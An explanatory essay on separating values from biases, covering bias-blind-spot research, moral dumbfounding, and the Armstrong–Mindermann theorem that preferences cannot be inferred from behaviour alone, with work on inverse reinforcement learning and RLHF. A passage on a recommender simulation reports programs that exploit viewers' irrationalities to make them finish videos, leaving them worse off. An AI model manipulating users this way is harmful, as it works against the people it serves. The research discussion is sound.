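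FORRT's *The Bias Blind Spot*, an entry in a database of replications, describes the replication of the original 2002 study as mixed. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) again found that people rate themselves as less biased than others, with a large gap of a full standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary). But they also found a gap of about a third of a standard deviation for personal shortcomings such as procrastination. The original study had found no gap for these, which Pronin explained by saying that people can see such shortcomings by looking inward. That explanation may still be partly right, because the gap was much smaller for shortcomings than for biases, but introspection can't be the only cause.

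Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, doubt that it is even the main cause. In two experiments with 1,057 people, they found smaller gaps, of 0.45 and 0.40 standard deviations, and tested three explanations.

There is only weak evidence that people with large blind spots are cleverer and really are less biased than others, as they believe. People who scored higher on a reasoning test did have slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). But when Mandel and colleagues tested people directly on six of the biases, a larger blind spot went with less actual bias for only one, the halo effect.

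Mandel and colleagues tested Pronin's explanation by asking people how they had made their ratings. Pronin and Kugler had found that people mostly looked inward when rating themselves and thought about general human behaviour when rating others. Mandel and colleagues' participants reported thinking more about general behaviour than looking inward in both cases, though by a smaller margin when rating themselves. How much a person favoured introspection when rating herself explained only about 1% of the variation in blind spots.

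Mandel and colleagues prefer an explanation based on the wording of the questionnaires. Before participants rate anyone, they read that psychologists have found that people show the bias in question. This gives them good reason to rate the average person as biased, but much less reason to rate any particular person that way, including themselves. As this account predicts, 74% of participants in the first experiment put the average person above the middle of the scale, and only 50% put themselves there. Participants' ratings of themselves also varied more than their ratings of the average person. In the original study, people rated one of their parents as no more biased than themselves on nearly every item, which hints at the same explanation.

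The variation in self-ratings is weak evidence because it would exist anyway, since participants differ from one another but were all rating the same average person. Mandel and colleagues also did not change the wording to see whether the gap shrank, which would have been the most direct test. Their case against introspection itself relies on introspection, because it uses people's reports of how they made a judgement.

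Given their explanation, the questionnaire gap still seems a poor measure of self-deception. The explanation works less well for the test-takers, because their observers were judging one particular person and had seen what she did. That experiment was small, but its result matters more for the donor. People who had condemned a test after failing it did not treat this as a clue about themselves. The donor's flat $50 is a similar clue, and she may disregard it because she knows she meant well.

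In another of Pronin and Kugler's experiments, students read an article about the limits of introspection and then rated themselves as no less biased than their classmates. Students who read an unrelated article still rated themselves as less biased. Pronin takes this as support for her account. Mandel and colleagues could reply that the article told students the findings apply to them too, which the questionnaires don't mention.

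### Means that come to look like ends

People can also forget why they wanted something. Greenberg describes someone who, when young, associates a lack of money with a lack of freedom. He values freedom, so he takes a well-paid job in finance, works extremely hard for thirty years and then realises that the job has deprived him of the freedom he wanted from it. Greenberg calls this a *value trap* and attributes it to association and inertia.

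This could happen gradually. At first the man wants money for the freedom it gives him, and he could say so. Each bonus then feels good in its own right, and after enough of them he no longer has to think of freedom to want the next. If the job later stops giving him freedom, nothing prompts him to reconsider, because he stopped thinking about that reason years ago. When he introspects, money seems worth having, but he cannot tell from this whether he still wants it as a means.

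Wanting something after its original purpose has gone does not prove that a person is trapped, because means sometimes become ends. A girl who takes up the violin to please her parents may still love playing it after they die, and she won't care if someone points out that it no longer pleases anyone else. A man who went into finance to gain freedom feels cheated when he sees that the job has made him less free. Their different reactions are some evidence of what each of them values now, though a person can also feel cheated, or fail to, for bad reasons.

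People also make the opposite mistake. Greenberg has heard people say that they have fun to avoid burning out, or build friendships to improve the world, and he doesn't believe them. He suspects that they have several intrinsic values but live among people who approve of only one or two, so they present the rest as means to those.

To find out what someone values for its own sake, Greenberg recommends imagining the thing without its effects. Money fails this test. A wonderful experience passes, because nobody needs to hear that it led to something else. For harder cases he compares pairs of imaginary worlds:

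- All the happiness in one world belongs to a single person. The other contains very slightly less, shared equally among three.
- Machines make everyone in one world believe, every second, that they are winning a Nobel Prize. People in the other are very slightly less happy, but most of their beliefs are true.
- One world is very slightly happier than the other because somebody brutally harmed a great many people to make it so.

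Anyone who prefers the less happy of two possible worlds apparently values something besides happiness, such as equality, truth or not doing harm. Greenberg once thought that, for strangers, he valued only happiness and the absence of suffering, but after more reflection he decided that he had misread his own mind. Others may have misread theirs in the same way. When he surveyed effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, 44% counted believing true things among their intrinsic values. He warns readers to be very cautious about such figures, because intrinsic values are very hard to measure.

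He also warns that the thought experiments can mislead. Someone who imagines a pile of gold coins that can't buy anything may still be secretly picturing making them into a statue of himself. A person who rejects the world of Nobel Prize machines may be worrying that the machines will break down. Pleasant feelings also cause confusion, since most people enjoy watching a kitten play with yarn but few would want to fill the universe with such kittens. A person's answers may also change with further reflection, or with what she had for breakfast.

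The donor could try her own version of this method by imagining that a stranger has already paid to cover every pond, so that her $50 would save no birds and the charity would return it. If she still feels some pull to send the money, she seems to care about taking part for its own sake, as well as about the birds. But she could also want to be admired for its own sake. The method separates what she wants for its own sake from what she wants for its effects, and a bias can be in either group.

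### Which impulses seem to be "really me"

A person with conflicting impulses may ask which of them is really hers. People often talk this way about inner conflict. An addict may want both to stay sober and to use drugs, but most people think that one of those desires belongs to who he really is.

Experiments suggest that people decide which desire belongs to someone's true self partly by asking which desire is good. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. A second study confirmed this and showed that the answers depended on the moral values of the person judging. In research of this kind, people have considered a man who is attracted to other men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Given the same information about him, liberals were more likely to locate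 his true self in the attraction, and conservatives in the belief.

Earlier studies found that whether an observer says a person values something, or has shown weakness of will, depends on whether the observer approves of it. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014) used the materials from those studies in the five experiments of *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, and traced the pattern to a belief that everyone is good deep down.

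Strohminger and colleagues (2017) report in a review of the evidence that the pattern is much the same whether people judge themselves or someone else, and that it holds across cultures. This makes self-flattery a less likely explanation because, as a contribution to Cognition and Culture's online *'True self' Journal Club* points out, people have less reason to flatter others.

If so, the donor's sense of which motives are really hers is not independent evidence. Suppose she already admires compassion and is a little ashamed of wanting to please her friend. The compassion will seem to come from her true self, and the wish to please will seem like interference. She may well be right about both, but she sorted them by a norm she already held, and if that norm is mistaken, her feeling of authenticity will be too. A woman brought up to think her own ambitions selfish could wrongly experience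 them as an intrusion on her real, self-sacrificing nature.

### When the reasons run out

When a person cannot explain why something matters to her, that can look like a sign of bias. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, who interviewed students in 2000 about harmless but offensive acts. In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Many students said this was wrong because it risked harm to a child or would hurt the pair emotionally. When the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled these things out, some admitted that they had no reason but still insisted that it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*, and took it as a sign that people judge by intuition and use reasoning mostly to defend the judgement afterwards.

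Royzman, Kim and Leeman replied in 2015 that the students may have had reasons. Many readers do not believe the story's assurances. They think that sex between siblings is likely to do harm, and they may condemn Julie and Mark for taking the risk. Others think that breaking an important social norm is wrong even when no one suffers. When Royzman and colleagues excluded everyone with either kind of reason, hardly any dumbfounded people remained.

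Cillian McHugh and colleagues reproduced dumbfounding in experiments published in 2017, though how often it appears depends on what counts as dumbfounding. They later argued that Royzman and colleagues had credited participants with reasons too readily. A person may agree with a reason she is shown even though she could not have stated it herself, and she may not apply it to other cases. Her agreement therefore does not show that the reason produced her judgement. Dumbfounding probably occurs, but less often than Haidt's interviews suggested.

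Even if a student had no reason at all for her judgement, that would not show it was biased. Greenberg observes that if someone values freedom for its own sake, asking her why is like asking why she cares about her own pleasure. She may have no further reason. If every value needed another value to justify it, the justifications would go on forever or form a circle. Anyone who thinks they can stop must accept that some values have no further reason. So if lacking a reason were enough to prove a bias, people's most basic values would all be biases.

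The interviews can show that an opinion wasn't based on the reason given for it. If a student says that incest is wrong because of the risk to a child, and her opinion doesn't change when she accepts that there is no risk, then it was based on something else. That might have been disgust or a conviction about what siblings owe each other, and she might give no other reason in either case.

The donor therefore need not worry if she can't explain why a bird's suffering matters, because her reasons have to stop somewhere and that is a sensible place. She should be less comfortable if she can't tell her friend why 200,000 suffering birds call for no more help than 2,000, since her concern for each bird seems to call for more.

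## Can a person's values be worked out from their choices?

The donor has made only one or two decisions, so she might blame her uncertainty on a lack of data. Suppose instead that an observer could watch someone choose as often as he liked. A buyer hears a number and then makes an offer for a box of chocolates, always $15 plus half the number. He offers $20 after hearing 10 and $40 after hearing 50. The observer knows the rule and can predict every offer, but he wants to know what the chocolates are worth to the buyer.

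Perhaps the box is worth $30 to him, and anchoring pulls his offer halfway towards the number. This fits his offers, since halfway from 30 to 10 is 20, and halfway from 30 to 50 is 40.

Or perhaps the box is worth only $20, anchoring pulls him just as strongly, and he also overbids by $5 every time. After hearing 10 he drops from 20 to 15 and adds 5. After hearing 50 he rises from 20 to 35 and adds 5. The offers are $20 and $40 again, and the match holds for any number n, because

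20/2 + n/2 + 5 = 15 + n/2

Any other value also fits the offers if the overbid changes to match. A buyer who thinks the box is worth $100 and always underbids by $35 would make the same offers.

He may also have no bias at all. Suppose he dislikes offering more or less than $30, which he considers the right price for the box, and equally dislikes offering more or less than n, the number he has just heard. If his dissatisfaction with an offer x is (x − 30)² + (x − n)², he is least dissatisfied with the offer midway between 30 and n, which is again 15 + n/2. Few people will believe that he cares about staying close to a number he has just heard, but his offers are no evidence against it.

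The difference would matter to a friend buying the chocolates for him. If the box is worth $30 to him, she should pay up to $30, and if it is worth $20, only up to $20. If he really cares about the number, she should first ask him what number he heard.

The observer could ask for an offer without mentioning a number. A buyer who values the box at $30 should then offer $30, and one who values it at $20 and overbids by $5 should offer $25. If the buyer offers $30, the $5 overbid is ruled out, but he could still value the box at $20. He may start out $10 too high, with anchoring then pulling the inflated figure halfway to any number he hears. This buyer would offer $30 when he hears no number and 15 + n/2 when he hears the number n.

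### Policies, planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a repair like this is always possible. Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which researchers try to infer what someone wants from what they do.

Their proof uses three terms. A person's *policy* is what she would do in every possible situation. Her *reward function* gives each action in each situation a number for how much she wants it. Her *planner* is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, and it contains all her skill and all her biases. If p is the planner, R the reward function and π the policy, then

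p(R) = π

Any planner and reward function that satisfy this equation are a *decomposition* of the policy. Together they separate what she wants from how well she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so he has nothing left to learn by watching her.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π from every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

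This planner is an absurd account of a human being, since it describes someone who would act the same way whatever she wanted. But it shows that behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward function. The observer can't tell from the offers whether the chocolates are worth nothing to the buyer or a thousand dollars. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is don't imply what ought to be without a further premise.

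Even a cautious helper cannot find a course of action that would turn out tolerably well whatever the person wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that shows this. The *regret* of a course of action is how far it falls short of the best one available. Whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which his regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

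Behaviour alone can't rule out either a reward function R or −R, the same function with every sign reversed. A helper who has only behaviour to go on therefore can't avoid the risk of serving the person badly. Take the R with the widest gap between the best and worst courses of action. The best course under R is the worst under −R, so whatever the helper does, the amounts by which it falls short of the best under R and under −R add up to the whole gap. At least one of those shortfalls must be half the gap or more.

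### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might expect this preference, known as Occam's razor, to dispose of the absurd planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising claim is that it doesn't. They describe three degenerate decompositions, which for the chocolate buyer would be as follows:

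- He wants nothing. The reward for every action is zero, and his planner produces the offer 15 + n/2 regardless.
- He wants to do exactly what he does. The reward is 1 for offering 15 + n/2 and 0 for any other offer, and his planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. He is perfectly rational.
- He hates exactly what he does. The reward is −1 for offering 15 + n/2 and 0 for any other offer, and his planner takes whichever action has the lowest. He is perfectly perverse.

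They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a description of something. Suppose we have the shortest program for the simplest decomposition of the buyer's policy, whatever that is. Adding one instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns it into a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three decompositions above, for example by giving a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy recommends. None of the three therefore needs a program much longer than the one for the simplest decomposition, so all three are among the simplest.

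A fourth rival is more troubling because it is as detailed as the true account. It reverses both parts of a sensible decomposition, the planner and the reward function. The reversed planner, −p, does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite, so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. A sensible account of the donor might say that she wants birds to live and is rather bad with large numbers. In the reversed account, she wants them to die but is so bad at getting what she wants that she keeps paying to save them. The programs for the two accounts differ in length by little more than two minus signs.

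Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not remove the degenerate decompositions. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function would not remove them either, because each of the three decompositions already has one trivially simple part.

### What the simplicity argument leaves open

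The first theorem does not depend on any view of simplicity. The results about simplicity hold only for programming languages in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or inserting a minus sign, take a short program, as they do in familiar languages. But one could invent a language in which the sensible decomposition has the code "0" and all its rivals have enormously long codes. For any two languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large depending on the languages, and there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

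Even a slightly longer program can make a theory much less likely. A standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's probability for every extra bit in its program, so ten extra bits, a trivial length for a program, would make a theory about a thousand times less likely. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, complained that the constant in an earlier draft's proofs could be large and that the draft gave no upper limit for it (NeurIPS 2018).

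Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible decomposition is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, which they argue for but do not prove. A sensible decomposition would have to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, including why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also depend on judgements that vary from person to person. In a 1984 study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People disagree about which choices are rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. Finally, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for separating wants from errors and have not found one.

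The natural objection is that the shortest program for a person's policy might work by running her real planner on her real reward function. The sensible decomposition would then be the simplest, because every degenerate one contains the policy and so would have to contain the sensible decomposition too. The shortest program would probably work this way if people had something like a list of goals and a separate, somewhat faulty device for pursuing them. But if wanting and erring are mixed together throughout the brain, the shortest program for predicting what someone does may not represent either.

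The same NeurIPS reviewer first called the complexity assumption strong and unjustified, then found the reply convincing. The case for the assumption is reasonable, but the failure to find a simple rule is weak evidence, since people have overlooked simple rules for long periods in other subjects. Even if the assumption is false, the reversed decomposition is still about as simple as the sensible one.

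Physicists can tolerate this sort of ambiguity because it doesn't affect their predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could favour general relativity over this theory, but both predict the same orbits. Rival accounts of what a person wants can also make identical predictions about her, but someone trying to help her would act differently depending on which account they accepted.

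A comment on the post gives the example of a man who drinks coffee every morning and has never tried heroin. He may wish he could do without coffee, in which case drinking it is his mistake. But if he tried heroin, he would probably behave as though he wanted it, so a different model of his errors could treat his abstinence as the mistake and still make the same predictions about everything he will do.

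### With unlimited data

The researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in 2015 without proving a theorem. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and asked how to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He called this the *easy* goal inference problem because these assumptions remove the practical obstacles, but he thought it was still wide open.

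He thinks better prediction does not solve the problem. Researchers normally prefer whichever model predicts best, but a perfect model of a person would predict her mistakes along with everything else, and a machine that followed it would copy them. To do better than she does, the machine would have to separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to discard. This requires an *error model*, a description of how, how often and in which direction her judgements go wrong. Her behaviour doesn't come with its mistakes labelled, so researchers can't train an error model in the usual way, by rewarding accurate predictions.

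Christiano also doesn't expect a general theory of the brain to separate values from biases. The most principled answer to what the human brain is optimising is probably something like reproductive success, which hardly anyone would accept as an account of what they value.

He allows an exception for narrow tasks. When someone is driving, it is reasonable to assume that she wants to arrive safely and soon, and that a wobble of the steering wheel is an error. Simple error models have been good enough for tasks like this. He doubts they would be good enough for designing a city or running a company, where people disagree about what counts as doing it well.

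The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people treat something as having beliefs and desires because this helps them predict it. In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong thinks that attributing preferences to a person has another purpose, which is to find out what she wants so that others can help her get it. On that view, an attribution could predict her behavior perfectly and still not serve this purpose.

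### Looking inside the mind

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is only about behaviour. Two people with the same policy may reach it by different mental steps, and those steps might show what each of them wants.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and loses only if Bob is holding the last two tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. Her call is consistent with either aim, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

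If someone could read the procedure Alice followed, the ambiguity might disappear. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, and in the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is *below* a half.

That is convincing because the procedures come with labels. A programmer can name a quantity "chance of winning", but a neuroscientist who found the corresponding activity in Alice's brain would have to work out what it stood for. In the comments on another post by Armstrong, the researcher Steven Byrnes asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it wouldn't without a rule for inferring a person's beliefs, preferences and biases from the state of their brain.

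Such a rule might be that a person wants whatever her brain uses to rank the outcomes it compares. This could settle Alice's case, but it would also count an addict's craving as something he wants, and an addict who hates his craving could reasonably reject the rule. The complete record of what produced the donor's $50 had the same gap.

In practice, someone who knew Alice would watch her play other hands, especially ones where she could see Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work, but reply that the observer would already be assuming a lot about how people pursue their aims, for example that Alice doesn't try to lose when she can see the cards and try to win when she can't.

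### What an added premise can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann call a premise of this kind a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what counts as a value or an error that observation of behaviour cannot supply. The chocolates show how much work it can do. Assume that the buyer doesn't care about the number for its own sake, and that anchoring is his only bias. If the box is worth v to him and anchoring pulls him a fraction k of the way to the number, his offer is

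(1 − k)v + kn

His offer rises by $20 when the number rises by 40, so k is a half. The $15 that doesn't depend on the number is therefore half of v, and the box is worth $30 to him. Two offers are now enough to determine its value to him, which even infinitely many could not do before. But if the observer had assumed that every buyer also overbids by $5, she would have concluded from the same two offers, just as confidently, that the box was worth $20 to him.

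The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions. Armstrong has proposed taking these assumptions from people's models of themselves and one another. Economists need a similar assumption when people's choices change depending on how the options are described.

*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) compares normative assumptions to labels on data. A program can't learn human values from unlabelled behaviour, but it might learn them from behaviour plus a limited number of labelled examples. Writing down every assumption would be hopeless, because many are too obvious for anyone to think of stating. One of the paper's examples is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry,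 and that this is not a good thing.

One simulation suggests that learning a few facts about a person might help a program a lot. The program recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to the viewer's preferences, such as its genre, and five that exploit her irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. She is more likely to watch to the end if these match her own five preferences and five irrationalities. When the program knew none of these ten facts at first, she finished fewer than 40% of its early choices, although this rose as it learnt. When it knew all ten, she finished about 77%. In another version, the program began with none but learnt one at random each time she rejected a video. It soon did almost as well as the program that knew all ten.

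This is less encouraging than it sounds, because Gorman and Armstrong decided in advance which features were preferences and which were irrationalities, which is the hard part. They also measured success by how many videos the viewers finished, which shows that the program could predict what viewers would do, but not that it had found their values. In their simulation, a program that always chose the video the viewer would like best got her to finish only about 46% of them, but left her better off than if she had been doing something else. The programs designed to get her to finish videos left her worse off, even when they had perfect information about her preferences.

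### Inferring preferences and biases together

Researchers have tried two main ways of supplying the missing premise. One is to assume what form a person's biases take and estimate their strength from the data. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for false beliefs and temptation. Its first example is a man who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A researcher who models his choices as rational, apart from some noise, will predict his smoking very well and conclude that he values it.

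One model of temptation is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value with delay, steeply at first and then more slowly. In the simplest version, a reward d days away is worth its full value divided by 1 + d. A person would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth only $55 to her now. But she would choose $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30, because today these are worth about $3.44 and $3.23 to her. When the thirtieth day arrived, she would change her mind and take the $100.

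Suppose that someone goes out to eat three times. Twice she ends up in a doughnut shop. The other time she goes to a vegetarian café, taking a longer route that avoids passing the doughnuts. A model that leaves out temptation implies that she prefers doughnuts, because she chose them more often, and can account for the café trip only as noise. In Evans and colleagues' model, the detour suggests that she knows she is easily tempted, and the probability that she really prefers the café is 0.59.

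Of 50 people who saw the same three outings, about 54% thought that she preferred the café. That is close to the model's figure, but with only 50 people it is hard to distinguish from an even split. Using people as the standard also brings in whatever normative assumptions they share. The model makes a normative assumption too, since it treats a person's wants before discounting as her preferences and the extra pull of nearby rewards as a bias. Someone who thinks that people know best what they want when the doughnut is in front of them would interpret the three outings differently.

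The other approach is to learn the biases from data instead of specifying their form. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated people who walked around small grids where some squares were rewarding and others unpleasant. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or easily tempted, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. A program had to work out which squares they wanted to reach.

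Shah and colleagues knew that the task was impossible without assumptions, so they tried to make few. They assumed that a demonstrator planned in the same way in every grid. They also assumed either that the demonstrator was close to rational or that the program had been told what the demonstrator wanted in some of the grids. They scored the results by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect by aiming for the squares that the program inferred were rewarding.

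| What the program assumed about the demonstrator | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Plans perfectly but acts with some noise | 79.7% |
| Plans in the same way everywhere; its wants are given for some grids | 89.5% |
| Plans in the same way everywhere and is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Plans in the same way everywhere, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

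The program in the last row learnt almost nothing about what the demonstrators wanted, yet it predicted them better than the program that assumed near-rationality. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of the demonstrator that planned perfectly, compared with 64% for the other program. The impossibility theorem allows for a model that predicts a person well but is worthless as a guide to what she wants.

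Learning the biases usually did better than assuming the wrong ones, but Shah and colleagues thought this gain was small compared with the loss from planning less accurately. To learn a planner, they had to use a neural network that could only plan approximately. For the perfect demonstrator, an exact hand-built planner recovered 98% of the reward and the learnt ones about 87%. But the exact planner was much less dependable, averaging only 72% across all twelve demonstrators because it did very badly with several that acted noisily.

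Experimenters can sometimes know what a person wants in a few cases. Daniel Filan, interviewing Shah about the work, pointed out that they can pay people in lottery tickets. Anyone who prefers a ticket to nothing should want two tickets exactly twice as much as one, because two double the chance of the prize. An experimenter can then see how a person errs when she is trying to win tickets, and use this to interpret her other choices. This assumes that she makes the same sorts of mistakes about lottery tickets as about, say, her career, but Shah and colleagues expect people to have different biases for different tasks.

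### The cost of a wrong error model

The commonest error model in this field treats people as rational apart from noise. If two options are worth a and b to someone, the chance that she chooses the one worth a is

e^(βa) / (e^(βa) + e^(βb))

where β stands for how reliable she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she chooses the better option more and more consistently. This works tolerably when mistakes are scattered. But someone who makes the same mistake nine times in ten will appear to prefer the worse option, because in this model an option that a person usually chooses must be worth more to her. As Shah explained to Filan, the only alternative is to suppose that she tosses a coin each time and it keeps landing the wrong way up.

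Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans worked through a case of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work, and she does it on the last. A fully rational person would either do it on the first day or never do it, because waiting gains her nothing. By the sixth day, a model that assumes Alice acts rationally, with some random noise, assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the work. When she finally does it, the model's estimate jumps back roughly to where it began, and the model treats her choices on all nine days as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

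A wrong model of a person's values can also go undetected because it predicts their choices well. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does a boring job for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring jobs will be right 99% of the time. A model that recognizes her real goal could be right every day, but if it gets her plan slightly wrong, it might be right less than 99% of the time. An observer who chose between the models by their accuracy would then pick the wrong one, and might try to help her by finding her more boring work.

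A bias can help reveal what a person wants if the observer knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, describe a choice between two rewards that both lie close to a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from both, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the one she likes better. An observer who knows she is overoptimistic learns more from her choice than from the rational person's, but one who thinks she is rational might conclude that she doesn't mind falling into the hole.

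Companies that train language models on which of two answers people prefer face a version of this problem. Some researchers have adjusted β to trust people's choices less in situations where bias is likely. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that this discounts everyone in the situation equally, including those who avoided the bias, and proposes varying β with each response instead. Somebody still has to decide which responses show the bias, so the method still depends on a normative assumption.

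### Whether experiments can help

If watching people is not enough, an observer might intervene and see how they react. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would reveal a bias. Its simulated users choose repeatedly among options that either succeed or fail, and gradually learn which are best. A biased user sometimes perceives a failure as a success. The observer sees which options the users choose, but not whether those choices succeed.

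Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 40% of the time, and a regular customer misremembers half of the bad meals as good. She then remembers 40% + 30% = 70% of her meals there as good. If she misremembers meals at other restaurants in the same way, she will choose exactly as a person with an accurate memory would in a town with better restaurants. Biechy and colleagues prove that for a fixed bias like this one, the two people's choices match perfectly however long an observer watches. They also tested whether several statistical methods could tell the two kinds of people apart by their choices, and the methods were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

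Interference works better against confirmation bias, in which a user discounts failures more heavily the more she expected success. If the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, a biased user keeps choosing it after an unbiased user would have given up. In the simulations, 16 forced failures in a row were enough to separate the two fairly reliably. Biechy and colleagues tested no human users, and they point out that real people would be frustrated long before that and that deceiving them about outcomes would be wrong. They also show that forced failures cannot reveal anything about some fixed biases, such as a tendency to overlook some successes while seeing every failure correctly.

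This does not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. A policy covers what a person would do in every situation, including any that an experimenter might create, so the theorem accounts for every possible behavioural experiment. The forced failures help because Biechy and colleagues assumed that every user wants successes and learns in a particular way. They then had only two planners to choose between, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner.

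Observing people in more varied situations has a similar benefit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough, an inferred reward function can carry over to new environments even when the data do not fully determine it. But these methods usually learn from experts and assume that the experts are good at getting what they want.

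The donor could collect more data by writing cheques for 20 birds, 2,000 and 2 million. If she gave $50 every time, she would know her policy and could predict her next cheque. She still couldn't tell whether she was neglecting the number of birds or had never cared about it, because every cheque would fit both explanations.

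## How can someone learn from judgements that may be biased?

The donor can't tell from her cheques whether she values helping regardless of the number of birds, but she can also draw on other judgements. She thinks that each bird's suffering matters, that $50 is about right, and that if she could rescue only one of two flocks, she ought to choose the larger. Any of these judgements may be mistaken, but a source that is sometimes wrong can still be useful. Someone who knows that their bathroom scale reads two kilos too heavy can still find their weight by subtracting two kilos.

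The scale's error model is a single number. An error model for her judgements would have to specify how often she goes wrong, in which direction, by how much, and in what circumstances (when the numbers are large, say, or when a friend is asking). It would also have to specify which of her judgements tend to go wrong together. People easily forget this, although it often determines how much they can learn.

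### Noise and shared bias

The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2013) explains why in his doctoral thesis, using two compasses. The first is off by up to 90 degrees, at random and equally often to either side, so its owner can find north quite accurately by averaging many readings. The second is the same compass after someone has taken one reading and adjusted it to always point roughly in that direction. It still carries some information, because that one reading was better than a guess. But from a thousand further readings, its owner would only learn more exactly what the first one was.

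The donor's nightly figures work the same way. Suppose noise moves her figure up or down by about $6 on a typical evening. The noise in her average over n evenings is then about $6/√n, which is $1.90 after ten evenings and 60 cents after a hundred. If the picture of the oiled bird also adds $15 every evening, and ought not to, her average after a hundred evenings is still about $15 too high.

She could ask other people, but this helps only so far as their errors are independent of hers. If the errors in any two of n equally reliable judgements have a correlation of r, then averaging all n is worth no more than averaging

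n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. When r is 0.5, ten judgements are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth not quite two. Friends who grew up with the same charity appeals may well be correlated to that degree.

### What a strong conviction is worth

Bayes's rule gives the value of a single piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if it is a value) / (chance of the evidence if it is a bias)

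Suppose the donor has no idea whether her indifference to the number is a value or a bias, so her odds are 1 to 1. She thinks hard about 200,000 birds and becomes strongly convinced that the number should make no difference. If her indifference is a value, a conviction like this is very likely, say 90%. If it is a bias, the conviction is still 80% likely, because biases change how things seem. Her odds become 9 to 8, and the probability that her indifference is a value rises from 50% to 53%.

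A strong conviction is evidence of a value only to the extent that such convictions accompany values more often than biases. On these figures, they accompany both most of the time.

A better test would be one that values usually pass and biases usually fail. She might watch a film that shows 2,000 birds one after another and then 200,000 at the same pace, so that she can't help taking the number in. Suppose there is a 90% chance that she will still say $50 if the number doesn't matter to her, but only a 30% chance if she had merely failed to take it in. If she still says $50, the probability that her answer reflects a value rather than a bias would then rise from 50% to 75%.

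| What she finds | Chance if a value | Chance if a bias | Probability of a value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong conviction | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| No strong conviction | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| She still says $50 after the film | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| She changes her answer after the film | 10% | 70% | 13% |

Not feeling convinced would be stronger evidence about whether she is biased than feeling convinced is. She is likely to feel convinced whether or not she is biased, but a lack of conviction is twice as likely if she is biased.

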